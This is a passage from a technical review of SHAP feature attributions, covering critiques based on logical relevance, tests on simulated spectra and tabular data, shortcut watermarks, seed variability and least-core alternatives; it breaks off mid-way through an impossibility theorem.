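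Explanations can be stable but inaccurate. Summarising the background data as 100 cluster centres made the reruns much more consistent, but on Give Me Some Credit the top three inputs then differed from those obtained with the full background data in 78% to 90% of comparisons. A newer method, "compress then explain", picks background examples that represent the whole dataset well. It reduced disagreement about the top input on Give Me Some Credit from 43% to 32%. Conditional SHAP was slightly more stable than interventional SHAP on the diabetes data, but its top input still changed in 5% to 6% of comparisons.

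Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the SHAP library's estimates with exact Shapley values on 3,200 examples from six datasets with at most ten yes-or-no inputs each. The library ordered every pair of inputs correctly for only 3.5% of the examples, while 70% had no more than eight pairs in the wrong order. Some of these errors may be trivial, because a tiny estimation error can separate inputs whose exact values are equal.

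### When an irrelevant input ranks first

Huang and Marques-Silva also argue that SHAP values can mislead even when they are computed exactly. Their argument relies on a logical definition of relevance, under which an input is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to a minimal sufficient set. The values of the inputs in such a set guarantee the prediction, but would not if any one of them were free to change.

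One of the classifiers in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if $x_4 = 1$ and exactly one of the other three inputs is 0. Otherwise it outputs 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1), it outputs 0 because none of the first three inputs is 0.

Fixing the first three inputs at 1 guarantees this output, whatever $x_4$ is. If any of the three can vary, it could become 0 and change the output to 1. The first three inputs therefore form the only minimal sufficient set, and $x_4$ is logically irrelevant.

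To calculate the SHAP value of $x_4$, suppose all 16 combinations of inputs are equally likely. The inputs are then independent, so the interventional and conditional rules agree. The effect of learning that $x_4 = 1$ depends on how many of the other inputs are already known:

| Other inputs known | Expected output before learning $x_4$ | Expected output after | $x_4$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
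| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the inputs arrive in random order, each row is equally likely, so $x_4$ gets the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The average output is 3/16, so the four SHAP values add up to −3/16. The other three inputs therefore get −23/192 each, or about −0.12, which means that the logically irrelevant input has the largest SHAP value in absolute terms.

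This does not violate the null-player property, because the model does use $x_4$, which works like an on-switch. When it is on, an output of 1 becomes more likely, so $x_4$ gets a positive SHAP value. The relevant inputs rank lower partly because they split their credit. Treated as one player, they get −0.28, while $x_4$ gets 0.09.

The gap grows with the number of inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that similar examples exist for any number of inputs from four up, using the same kind of classifier with more inputs alongside the switch. With 100 relevant inputs, the irrelevant switch gets about 0.01 and each relevant input gets about −0.0001, so the switch's attribution is about 100 times as large in magnitude.

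*Explainability is Not a Game*, by the same researchers, examines all classifiers with four yes-or-no inputs. In more than 55% of them, a logically irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one, and in 1.9% it can rank first. These percentages give equal weight to every possible classifier, most of which look nothing like a trained model, so they don't indicate how often the problem occurs in practice.

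### Extension to smooth models

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) show in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* that the problem also affects models that predict a continuous quantity, so treating class labels as numbers cannot be its only cause. In the simplest example, the model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 whenever the first input is 1. When the first input is 0, it outputs −0.5 if the second is 0 and 1.5 if the second is 1.

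At the point (1, 1), the first input alone guarantees an output of 1. Learning it before the second input raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after the second input lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. SHAP averages these two changes, so the only relevant input gets a value of zero, while the irrelevant one gets 0.25.

The paper then constructs continuous functions with the same pattern of expected outputs and therefore the same kind of SHAP values. Some are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the inputs. Others can be differentiated any number of times. Relevance for such models requires a tolerance, and two outputs count as the same if their difference is smaller than that tolerance. Smoothness alone therefore does not prevent the mismatch between SHAP and logical relevance.

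### Two different questions

Logical relevance concerns which inputs are enough to guarantee a prediction, while SHAP explains why the output differs from its average, so the mismatch does not show that SHAP fails at its own task. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) draws a similar distinction between selecting inputs that answer a "why" question and assigning relative importance to inputs.

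In an example from *Explainability is Not a Game*, a college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the others, it predicts 4 for arts students from non-urban homes, 7 for arts students from urban homes and 0 for everyone else. For an honours science student from an urban home, honours status alone determines the prediction, yet SHAP gives it 0, while giving the urban home 0.08 and science −0.5.

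Honours status is the only relevant input, so these values explain poorly what guarantees the prediction. But the student's prediction is 0.42 below the average of about 1.42, and studying science is a reasonable explanation for that difference, because only arts students get high predictions. If the model instead predicted 2 and 3 for the two groups of arts students, honours status would become the most important input, even though the predictions for honours students would not change.

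*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* disputes a claim by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to predictions before SHAP existed, that an input with no influence on a prediction gets a contribution of zero. The objection is also a fair criticism of how people describe SHAP. A person who reads a large SHAP value as "changing this input would change the prediction" will sometimes be wrong, even when the calculation is exact and the model uses the input.

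### Changing the payoff

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, trace the mismatch to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. They start from a similarity test, which checks whether the prediction stays the same. Replacing the score with the probability of passing this test removes the dependence on the numbers assigned to classes. This change alone does not correct the ranking for the four-input classifier. The probability that the output stays 0 is one minus the expected output, so all four SHAP values would change sign and $x_4$ would still rank first.

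A stricter payoff solves this by assigning a set of inputs 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the four-input example, each of the first three inputs then gets 1/3 and $x_4$ gets 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) compares such payoffs to those in voting games, where a coalition either wins or loses.

For one class of Boolean circuits, fast algorithms can compute ordinary SHAP values exactly, but deciding whether an input is logically relevant is NP-complete. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore argued that any definition that gives zero to the irrelevant inputs and no others is unlikely to have a fast algorithm for these circuits.

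The stricter payoff would also be unhelpful for the spectrum with one peak and 900 faint background inputs. A set of inputs is sufficient only if it guarantees the prediction for every possible value of the other inputs, however improbable. If the inputs have no upper or lower limit, an extreme value of any one of them could reverse the prediction, so only the full set of 901 is sufficient. Every input, including the peak, would then get 1/901 of the credit, and the background would get 99.9% in total.

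## Tests on data with a planted signal

Researchers who create data with a planted signal know which inputs carry it, so they can check whether SHAP finds it. But a model may use only part of the signal, or rely on something else in the data. SHAP attributions that correctly describe the model will then look wrong when compared with the planted signal.

### Simulated spectra

SHAP passed a simple test on spectra with strong peaks. In *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2025) generated noisy spectra with three well-separated peaks and trained a transformer, a type of neural network, to predict the height of the first peak. The heights ranged from 0.5 to 2, and the average was 25 times the noise's standard deviation of 0.05. The network's typical error on 500 new spectra was about 4% of the average height.

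The absolute SHAP values were largest in a narrow region around the first peak. When the researchers fitted a bell curve to each map, the curve's centre followed the true position of the peak. The fit shows that the largest values were in the right place, but not how much importance SHAP assigned elsewhere.

In *SpecReX*, Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2025) examined the rest of the attribution map. They simulated three sets of Raman spectra, trained neural networks on 10,000 spectra per class, and compared three versions of SHAP (KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP) with their own method, Spec-ReX. Spec-ReX replaces stretches of a spectrum with a plausible featureless curve and credits the stretches needed to preserve the network's prediction. The researchers scored each map by counting its peaks. The ranges for SHAP cover all three versions and both classes.

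| Distinguishing peaks in each class | Network accuracy | Peaks in the Spec-ReX maps | Peaks in the SHAP maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, plus a decoy at a random position | about 83% | 2 | 276–285 |
| Two, plus a decoy at a random position | 100% | 5 and 23 | 279–283 |
| One of 18 peaks, with more noise | about 83% | 1 and 11 | 582–601 |

The SHAP maps generally highlighted the true peaks, but they also highlighted so many others that a spectroscopist would struggle to tell which were the true ones. The maps had just as many peaks when the network was always right, so poor training is not the main explanation.

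However, counting peaks gives a tiny ripple the same weight as a tall peak. In a series of independent random numbers, about one value in three is higher than both its neighbours, however small the numbers are. A map could therefore have hundreds of peaks and still have most of its attribution at the right one. The count shows that the SHAP maps were rough, but it doesn't measure how much of the attribution was in the wrong place.

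### Peaks added to realistic mixtures

Blake, Kelly and colleagues (2026) measured the attributions themselves in a later study by the same group, *Causal responsibility based explainable AI for vibrational spectroscopy*. They mixed measured spectra of pure biochemicals on a computer and added noise and small shifts in wavenumber. Of the four classes, one had no artificial peaks and the others had one, two and three. A small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, classified the spectra with 99.9% accuracy.

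The researchers compared GradientSHAP with Spec-ReX and Grad-CAM, which uses a network's last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions. They calculated the share of each map's credit that fell on the planted peaks, and the overlap, which is the number of inputs both highlighted and planted divided by the number either highlighted or planted. An input counted as highlighted if its value was above half the map's maximum after scaling.

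| Method | Replacement for hidden inputs | Share of credit on planted peaks | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | Average spectrum of the dataset | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| GradientSHAP | Random spectrum from another class | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| GradientSHAP | Mean intensity of the same spectrum | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Spec-ReX | Smooth curve | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Spec-ReX | Straight line | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Spec-ReX | Mean intensity | 0.22 | 0.07 |
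| Spec-ReX | Minimum intensity | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Grad-CAM | Not applicable | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The best version of Spec-ReX assigned the planted peaks more than twice the share of importance that the best version of SHAP did. But the choice of replacement mattered more than the choice of method, and Spec-ReX did worse than every version of SHAP when it used the minimum intensity as the replacement. Real spectra have no planted peaks to help an analyst make that choice.

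Blake and colleagues rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1, which may also have put SHAP at a disadvantage. If they kept the negative SHAP values, the most negative value became 0 and inputs with a SHAP value of zero received a positive score. Suppose a map of 1,000 inputs has a value of 1 at each of 30 planted inputs, −0.1 at one other input and zero everywhere else. This map is almost perfect, but after rescaling, each zero becomes 0.09 and the planted inputs have only 25% of the total. The overlap measure is much less sensitive to this problem, and on it the best versions of the two methods were nearly equal.

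The planted peaks also don't perfectly describe what the network used. Any one of the three peaks in the last class was enough to identify it, so a network could ignore the other two. It could also use the absence of another class's peak as evidence. Some of the importance SHAP assigns outside a class's own peaks may therefore be correct, although Blake and colleagues treat it as noise.

### Finding DNA in a mixture

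In a more realistic test, the same researchers simulated mixtures with and without DNA and trained a network to tell them apart. DNA has many Raman peaks, and the researchers didn't know which ones the network would use. They measured the overlap and also the share of known DNA peaks that each map hit.

| Method | Share of DNA peaks hit | Overlap with DNA peaks |
|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.31 | 0.04 |
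| Spec-ReX | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.02 |

SHAP hit the most peaks, while Spec-ReX had a slightly larger overlap. A map that spreads credit widely tends to hit more peaks, but highlighting places without peaks lowers its overlap. The 0.01 difference in overlap is too small to separate the methods, since it comes from a single network. A hit rate of 0.31 isn't necessarily poor, because if the network used only a third of the DNA peaks, a correct map would hit only a third of them.

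The researchers then made real mixtures, dried drops of them on steel and measured about 16,000 spectra. They trained a new network to 93.3% accuracy. For spectra with DNA, SHAP found none of the known peaks, while Grad-CAM found 34% and Spec-ReX found 2%.

SHAP may still have been right about the network. It gave the most credit to a point at 1002 cm⁻¹ in spectra with DNA and at 1001 cm⁻¹ in spectra without it, so the researchers suggest that the network was using a small shift in one peak. When they deleted inputs from the DNA spectra in order of importance, the network's score also fell fastest with SHAP's ranking.

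Blake and colleagues got the opposite result in a second deletion test, after fine-tuning the network to cope with missing inputs. Removing the inputs that SHAP ranked lowest reduced performance by 0.11, while removing those it ranked highest had almost no effect. The two tests used slightly different networks, and neither establishes which parts of the spectrum the original network relied on.

### Tables with known signals

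It is easy to add uninformative inputs to tabular data. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) simulated data in which only two inputs determined the class. Mean absolute SHAP values ranked both above all the noise inputs for a decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network.

A harder simulation in *RoSHAP* (2026) has 1,000 inputs, only a few of which differ between the classes. The paper warns that a single SHAP run can miss important inputs and recommends repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data. Eight of the informative inputs ranked in the top 12 with either 10 or 1,000 resamples, but with 10, the lowest-ranked informative input fell to 317th, below hundreds of noise inputs. Resampling averages out some of the randomness in training, but a difference that arose by chance in the original data will tend to reappear in the resamples.

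In *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023), signal strength also mattered for random forests with correlated inputs. When the signal explained 40% of the variance in the outcome, TreeExplainer's SHAP values ranked the informative inputs only slightly above the others. For a signal that explained 10%, the paper lists three scores that still identified the informative inputs, and SHAP is not one of them.

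Signals that depend on several inputs together are harder to find. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025) planted interactions in simulated data and checked whether each method ranked them in its top ten. In six settings with 1,000 examples each, the SHAP method for trees found all the planted interactions in 0.1% to 2.9% of simulations, while two other methods found them practically every time. The test concerns SHAP's interaction scores, so it doesn't show that SHAP would give low values to the individual inputs involved.

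Held-out labels can help expose noise inputs. *LLpowershap* (2024) calculated SHAP values for a model's loss instead of its score. In its simulations, the values for noise inputs were roughly 1.5 to 4 times smaller on test data than on training data, while those for informative inputs did not drop similarly. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which an irrelevant input appeared useful only on the data that produced its accidental weight.

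### The Bank of England simulations

Correlation between inputs can spoil a ranking even when there is plenty of data. *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes simulated tables with 50,000 rows and 50 inputs. The outcome was a weighted sum of inputs plus noise. In one version the inputs were independent, and in the other their correlations had a median size of about 0.20.

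One study trained a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, then ranked the inputs with SHAP and three other methods. It compared these rankings with the true weights using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Over 500 runs, agreement for the top ten inputs was close to 1 when the inputs were independent. When the inputs were correlated, the median was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, and agreement was negative in some individual runs. Some of the three most important inputs dropped out of the top ten, while inputs with little or no true importance moved up.

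Cickovic and Serafino blame the explanation methods, which they say assume independent inputs. This is only part of the cause, because correlation also affects what a model learns. A forest can split on one input in place of another that is correlated with it, and SHAP will then correctly assign importance to the substitute. The resulting ranking differs from the formula that generated the data because the forest itself uses different inputs.

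The linear regression is a useful check because, with 50,000 rows, it should estimate the true weights very accurately unless some inputs are almost exact combinations of others. An input's mean absolute SHAP under the interventional rule is then proportional to the size of its weight times its spread. If all inputs have the same spread, the SHAP ranking should match the true ranking almost perfectly, with or without correlation. A poor ranking for this model would suggest unequal spreads or a version of SHAP that shares credit between correlated inputs.

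Cickovic and Serafino recommend grouping related inputs and reporting importance for each group. They acknowledge that defining sensible groups can be a research task in itself when many inputs are correlated.

A test's result also depends on which definition of importance is used as the ground truth. In their simulations, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen score each importance method separately against structural, marginal, conditional and Shapley importance. A method that gives credit to a proxy for an informative input can be right by one of these definitions and wrong by another.

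### When the model's formula is known

Researchers who write a model themselves, rather than train it, know how it uses its inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas to use as models, each a sum of terms that involve one or more inputs. The correct contribution of each term can be calculated from the formula. When a term combined two inputs, they added the two SHAP values and compared the sum with the term's contribution.

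SHAP was the most accurate of the five methods they tested, but its error grew with the number of inputs, the number of interactions and the number of inputs in each interaction. They also trained models with a known additive structure on real data. The next table compares the errors of SHAP and LIME, measured by cosine distance, which is 0 when the estimated contributions are proportional to the correct ones.

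| Data | Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS criminal records | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.062 |
| FICO credit applications | Neural network | 0.001 | 0.193 |
| MNIST handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.049 | 0.253 |

The growing error probably comes from estimating the SHAP values. By the additivity property, exact interventional SHAP values for the inputs in a term add up to that term's contribution minus its average. The researchers corrected for the average, so exact values should have no error, whatever the number of inputs. The test therefore measures how well a program approximates SHAP. It can't show whether SHAP divides an interaction sensibly among its inputs, because the comparison adds those values together.

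SHAPR, which estimates conditional SHAP, did worse than ordinary SHAP in the same study. Part of the reason is that conditional SHAP shares credit between correlated inputs, so it would disagree with the formula even if the estimates were perfect.

Different approximations of SHAP can give very different results on the same networks. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) compared them on synthetic time series without noise and with three levels of added noise. One measure scored how well each method identified the important points, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over the four versions of the data, sampling Shapley values directly scored 0.95 to 1.00 across three types of network, GradientSHAP scored 0.49 to 0.73, and KernelSHAP scored 0.00 on all three. KernelSHAP's poor result fits the earlier calculation of its sampling error, although the choice of settings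 could also have contributed.

### ChaosMining

*ChaosMining* (2024) is a larger benchmark of explanations for neural networks with many irrelevant inputs. It tested four methods: saliency (the gradient alone), DeepLIFT, feature ablation (replacing inputs with zero) and Integrated Gradients, on which GradientSHAP is based. It did not test SHAP.

In its standard test on tabular data, a network was trained on 8,000 examples with 100 noise inputs and between one and ten informative ones. Each method's score was the share of its top-ranked inputs that were informative. Saliency scored highest, and all four methods scored higher when the network predicted more accurately. Integrated Gradients was better at estimating the size of each contribution but worse at identifying the informative inputs.

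The difference between these two tasks matters for SHAP too, because even a crucial input has a SHAP value near zero on an example where it is close to its average. Suppose a linear model gives one informative input a weight of 1 and each of 100 noise inputs an accidental weight of 0.05, and all inputs are independent and normal with the same spread. In about 11% of examples, at least one noise input has a larger absolute SHAP value than the informative input. The informative input always has the largest gradient, and it also has the largest mean absolute SHAP value over many examples.

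The image test placed a small photograph of an object on a background about 50 times its area. Networks and explanation methods generally did better when the object was always in the same place and when the background was a photograph of flowers rather than random noise. A background that looks more complicated to a person can therefore be easier for a network to ignore.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

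Clark and colleagues tested whether attribution maps reveal that a network has learned a shortcut. They made three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the "confounded" version, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, so it helped to predict the animal. In the "balanced" version, half of each had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal, though a network could still use parts of it as a suppressor to remove its effect on the picture underneath. The third version had no watermarks.

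They trained convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three. The accuracy score, AUROC, is the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat, so guessing gives 0.5. They also divided the average absolute credit of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. The last two columns show this ratio for GradientSHAP, averaged over cats and dogs, on the same test images with and without the watermark.

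| Training images | AUROC, confounded test | AUROC, balanced test | AUROC, no watermarks | Relative credit with watermark | Relative credit without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 1.83 | 1.11 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.32 | 1.18 |

The confounded networks became much less accurate once the watermark no longer predicted the animal, which shows that they had used it. But their maps assigned the watermark only about 10% more relative importance than the balanced networks' maps did, and the maps that assigned it the most came from networks trained on images without it.

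The researchers then measured how much of the variation in relative credit each factor explained ($R^2$). For GradientSHAP, the presence of the watermark explained 63%, and whether training was confounded or balanced explained 2%. Across the five attribution methods they tested, presence explained at least 45%, and confounded versus balanced training at most 3%. Including the networks trained without watermarks raised the share that training explained to between 8% and 31%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, also gave the watermark between 1.6 and 1.8 times the average. Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution depends mainly on how much something stands out in the image, and very little on what the network has learned.

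A second experiment, which changed the lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, gave similar results. The AUROC of a network trained on the confounded images fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images. Most methods nevertheless assigned more importance to lightness in brighter images, regardless of how the network had been trained.

### Why the watermark stands out

Part of the result comes from the reference image. The researchers ran GradientSHAP with an all-zero (black) reference. With that reference, a pixel's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times its brightness, and the pale watermark makes pixels brighter. The researchers then inverted the colour code so that zero meant white, which left the information in the pictures unchanged. The networks were about as accurate as before, but GradientSHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area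 without a watermark. A set of real photographs would be a less arbitrary reference, although a watermark would still differ from most of them.

Taking absolute values probably hides much of the remaining difference between the networks. In a hypothetical linear model, the watermark brightens each of the 1,983 pixels it covers by one unit, and the weights on those pixels are independent and normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Confounded training then adds 0.1 to each of these weights.

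| Measure of the watermark's effect | Mean weight 0 | Mean weight 0.1 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute contributions | 1,582 | 1,590 | 0.5% |
| Typical size of the signed sum | 36 | 198 | More than fivefold |

The shortcut has a large effect on the score because the small changes all push in the same direction, but it hardly changes the sum of absolute values. The example shows that the watermark can get similar absolute credit in two networks that use it very differently, though not that signed sums would have separated the real networks. Comparing each network's score for the same photograph with and without the watermark would check directly how much the network uses it.

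Watermarks affected even the networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had watermarks. The high importance assigned to watermarks in these networks therefore at least partly reflects a real effect on their predictions.

Clark and colleagues still make a strong case against the common practice of treating a bright region in an unsigned map as evidence of a shortcut, because the watermark would have looked important whatever role it played in training. They acknowledge that they tested one type of network with default settings and did not control the information in the animals themselves. The experiment therefore can't show whether the watermark received more credit than the cat or dog.

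### When SHAP finds the signal

SHAP is most reliable at finding a few strong inputs that the model has learned to use, if the estimates are accurate and the ranking averages over many examples. It is less reliable when the signal is weak, when correlated inputs can replace each other, or when the signal lies in an interaction between inputs. Even when the largest SHAP values fall on the signal, as in the simulated spectra, much of the total attribution can fall on other inputs. The position of a strong, isolated peak in the map is therefore better evidence of where the signal lies than the total for a broad region.

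None of these experiments reproduces the situation Michelucci and Venturini describe, in which a strong peak competes with hundreds of faint but real differences in the background. A suitable test would plant both in the same spectra, train one model on all the inputs, and vary the number of examples from about 20 to several thousand. Removing each region in turn and retraining would measure how much information that region adds. To measure how much the original model relies on a region, researchers could swap that region between spectra without retraining and compare the change in accuracy with the region total and the group value.

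## What this means for attribution maps of large classifiers

Michelucci and Venturini expect similar problems outside spectroscopy. They cite genetics, where models trained on far more genes than patients have suggested biomarkers that clinical trials failed to confirm, and brain imaging, where some nearly perfect classifications resulted from head motion or biased sampling. They do not discuss classifiers of photographs or text, which are usually trained on many more examples.

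When a large classifier is trained on more data, credit in the background is more likely to reflect a real pattern in the data, though that pattern may still be an artefact. With 50,000 examples per class, the earlier formula gives a largest chance gap of only about 0.03 standard deviations among 150,000 irrelevant inputs, so accidental weights matter less. More data also helps a model learn faint real differences, as the earlier example with 900 faint inputs showed. The small-sample problems return when someone fine-tunes a large network on a few hundred medical images.

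### Patches instead of pixels

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which form about $10^{45{,}313}$ sets. Analysts therefore usually treat square patches, or irregular areas of similar colour called superpixels, as the players. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) divided images into 64 patches. Even 64 patches form about $10^{19}$ sets, so the paper estimated the SHAP values from 100 random orderings of the patches, which took 6,400 model evaluations per image.

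Treating each patch as a single player removes the cancellation between its pixels, but values from different patches can still cancel. Suppose a dog covers 8 of the 64 patches, each with a SHAP value of 0.3, while the values of the 56 background patches vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Summing absolute values gives 2.4 for the dog and about 4.5 for the background. Summing signed values still gives 2.4 for the dog, but the background total typically has a magnitude of only 0.6.

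What replaces a hidden patch also affects the map. For ordinary photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues used the average colour of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. With a single reference colour, any patch that already has that colour gets no credit, because hiding it changes nothing. If the reference is white, pure white snow gets a SHAP value of zero even in a model that recognises wolves by the snow around them. A grey square in the middle of a photograph is unlike anything in most training sets, so part of the credit may reflect the network's response to the square.

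### Video frames and words

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) applied Shapley values to six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. They treated each frame and each word as a player, and hid frames by making them black and words by replacing them with blank space.

One summary of the results adds up the absolute attribution values separately for the video, the question and the answer options, like a region total. The other averages them per frame or word before comparing the three. The table shows the results for the VideoLLaMA3 model, which received up to 180 frames, on 50 questions from the EgoSchema dataset.

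| Measure | Video | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share by summed absolute values | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Share by average per frame or word | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy lost when hidden | 26 points | 6 points | 48 points |

The video ranks above the question by the sum of its values but well below it by their average. Pollard and Wray introduced the average because many small values can inflate a sum. But hiding the whole video did much more damage than hiding the question, so the average is misleading for comparing the two as wholes. The model may depend on the video without depending on any particular frame. Treating the video, question and answer options as three players would compare them directly and require only eight combinations.

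A language model's output can also depend on combinations of words. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, changed the trolley problem, a moral dilemma, so that one answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o mini chose that answer only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to individual occurrences of "trolley", but replacing the word with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX, the researchers' method for finding influential combinations of inputs, identified an interaction between two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the errors.

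A high SHAP value for a word does not mean that rewording the prompt at that point will fix the answer, even if SHAP divided the credit correctly. If any one of four words is enough to trigger an error, each gets a quarter of the credit, but the error remains when only three are replaced. The choice of replacement also matters, because a synonym keeps most of a word's meaning, whereas hiding the word removes it.

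### Maps that change with the random seed

A neural network starts training with random weights and sees its examples in random order. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) measured how much this randomness affects attribution maps. They trained sets of 30 image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights and example order, and compared their maps for the same images. In one set, the networks' accuracies were all between 87.4% and 89.1%.

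For each image, they calculated the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. The ratio implies a rough similarity between the maps of two separately trained networks. Their shared part contributes $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ and each map has an average squared length of $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma\rVert^2$, so their cosine similarity is about $\text{SNR}^2/(1+\text{SNR}^2)$. A similarity of 1 means that the maps have the same pattern, and 0 means that they have nothing in common.

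The table gives the range over three network designs and two image collections. The last column uses this approximation.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied similarity of two maps |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.25–0.42 | 0.06–0.15 |
| Gradient alone | 0.44–0.59 | 0.16–0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.58–0.74 | 0.25–0.36 |
| LIME | 0.61–1.00 | 0.27–0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last layers | 0.82–3.17 | 0.40–0.91 |

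SHAP had the lowest ratio of the eight methods in every case. Woerl and colleagues stress that this doesn't make SHAP a bad method. Networks with similar accuracy can use different parts of an image, and a method that describes each network precisely will then produce different maps. Grad-CAM's maps are much coarser, so they have less detail that can differ between networks. Some of the variation in the SHAP maps may also be sampling error, which the experiment did not measure separately.

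In experiments with gradient maps, results were more stable for wider networks and less stable for deeper ones. Starting every network from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the random order of training examples also affects the results.

Averaging the maps of 30 networks raises the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, which brings even the lowest SHAP result to about 1.4. Averaging is sensible for a researcher who wants to learn about the data, but it would not help a patient whose hospital uses a single network, because the average may highlight regions that this network ignores.

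### Giving less credit to distractions

Nagarajan and colleagues use the term "contextual distractors" for parts of an image that help the classifier when little else is visible but lower the correct class's score in the complete image. SHAP can give these parts positive credit because it averages their effect over partly visible images as well as the complete one.

Suppose a cat covers two patches and the background is a third. The cat score depends on what is visible:

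| Visible patches | Cat score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Background | 1 |
| One cat patch | 2 |
| One cat patch and background | 5 |
| Both cat patches | 10 |
| All three | 9 |

The background adds 1 if it comes first, 3 if it comes second and −1 if it comes last. Its SHAP value is the average, 1, even though removing it from the full image would raise the score. Each cat patch gets 4.

The least core is another way to share a payoff. It looks for values $x_i$ that add up to the full payoff and give every group nearly as much as the group would earn alone:

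$$\sum_{i\in N}x_i = v(N) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i\in S}x_i \ge v(S)-\varepsilon \quad\text{for every group } S$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest shortfall that makes this possible. In the example, both cat patches together earn 10 and the background alone earns 1, but there are only 9 points to share. The smallest possible shortfall is 1, and the background then gets 0. The cat patches share 9 points, and any split that gives each of them between 4 and 5 is allowed. The least core can thus contain many solutions, and the user needs a further rule to choose one.

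To test this on a classifier, the researchers added a red marker to every dog image and 30% of the cat images in a training set of dogs, cats and birds. They computed attributions for cat images in which the marker raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered it when the cat was clear. For a convolutional network, marker patches had an average attribution of 0.22 under SHAP and 0.04 under the least core. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, the averages were 0.42 and −0.22.

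They also found natural distractors in ImageNet photographs, such as the fire on a stove or the flag on a flagpole, and compared them with other regions that affected the score. The table gives the average total of the signed patch values.

| Network and region | SHAP | Least core | SHAP gives more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, distractors | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% of regions |
| Convolutional network, other regions | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
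| Vision transformer, distractors | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| Vision transformer, other regions | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

The least core gave the comparison regions slightly more credit than SHAP did, so it does not simply give less credit to everything. But Nagarajan and colleagues chose the distractors because their effect changes sign, so the results don't show how common such regions are. Running the model with and without a region is a simpler way to find out whether it helps in the complete image. The difference between the two outputs is $v(N)-v(C)$, where $C$ is everything outside the region, and the proof of Nagarajan and colleagues' main theorem limits the region's least-core credit to that difference plus $\varepsilon$.

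### The impossibility theorem

An auditor often wants to know what would happen if part of an example changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot generally answer this. Their theorem applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness, which is the same as efficiency.
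- Linearity, which they define for models that add up separate functions of each input. Each input's attribution must then equal the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

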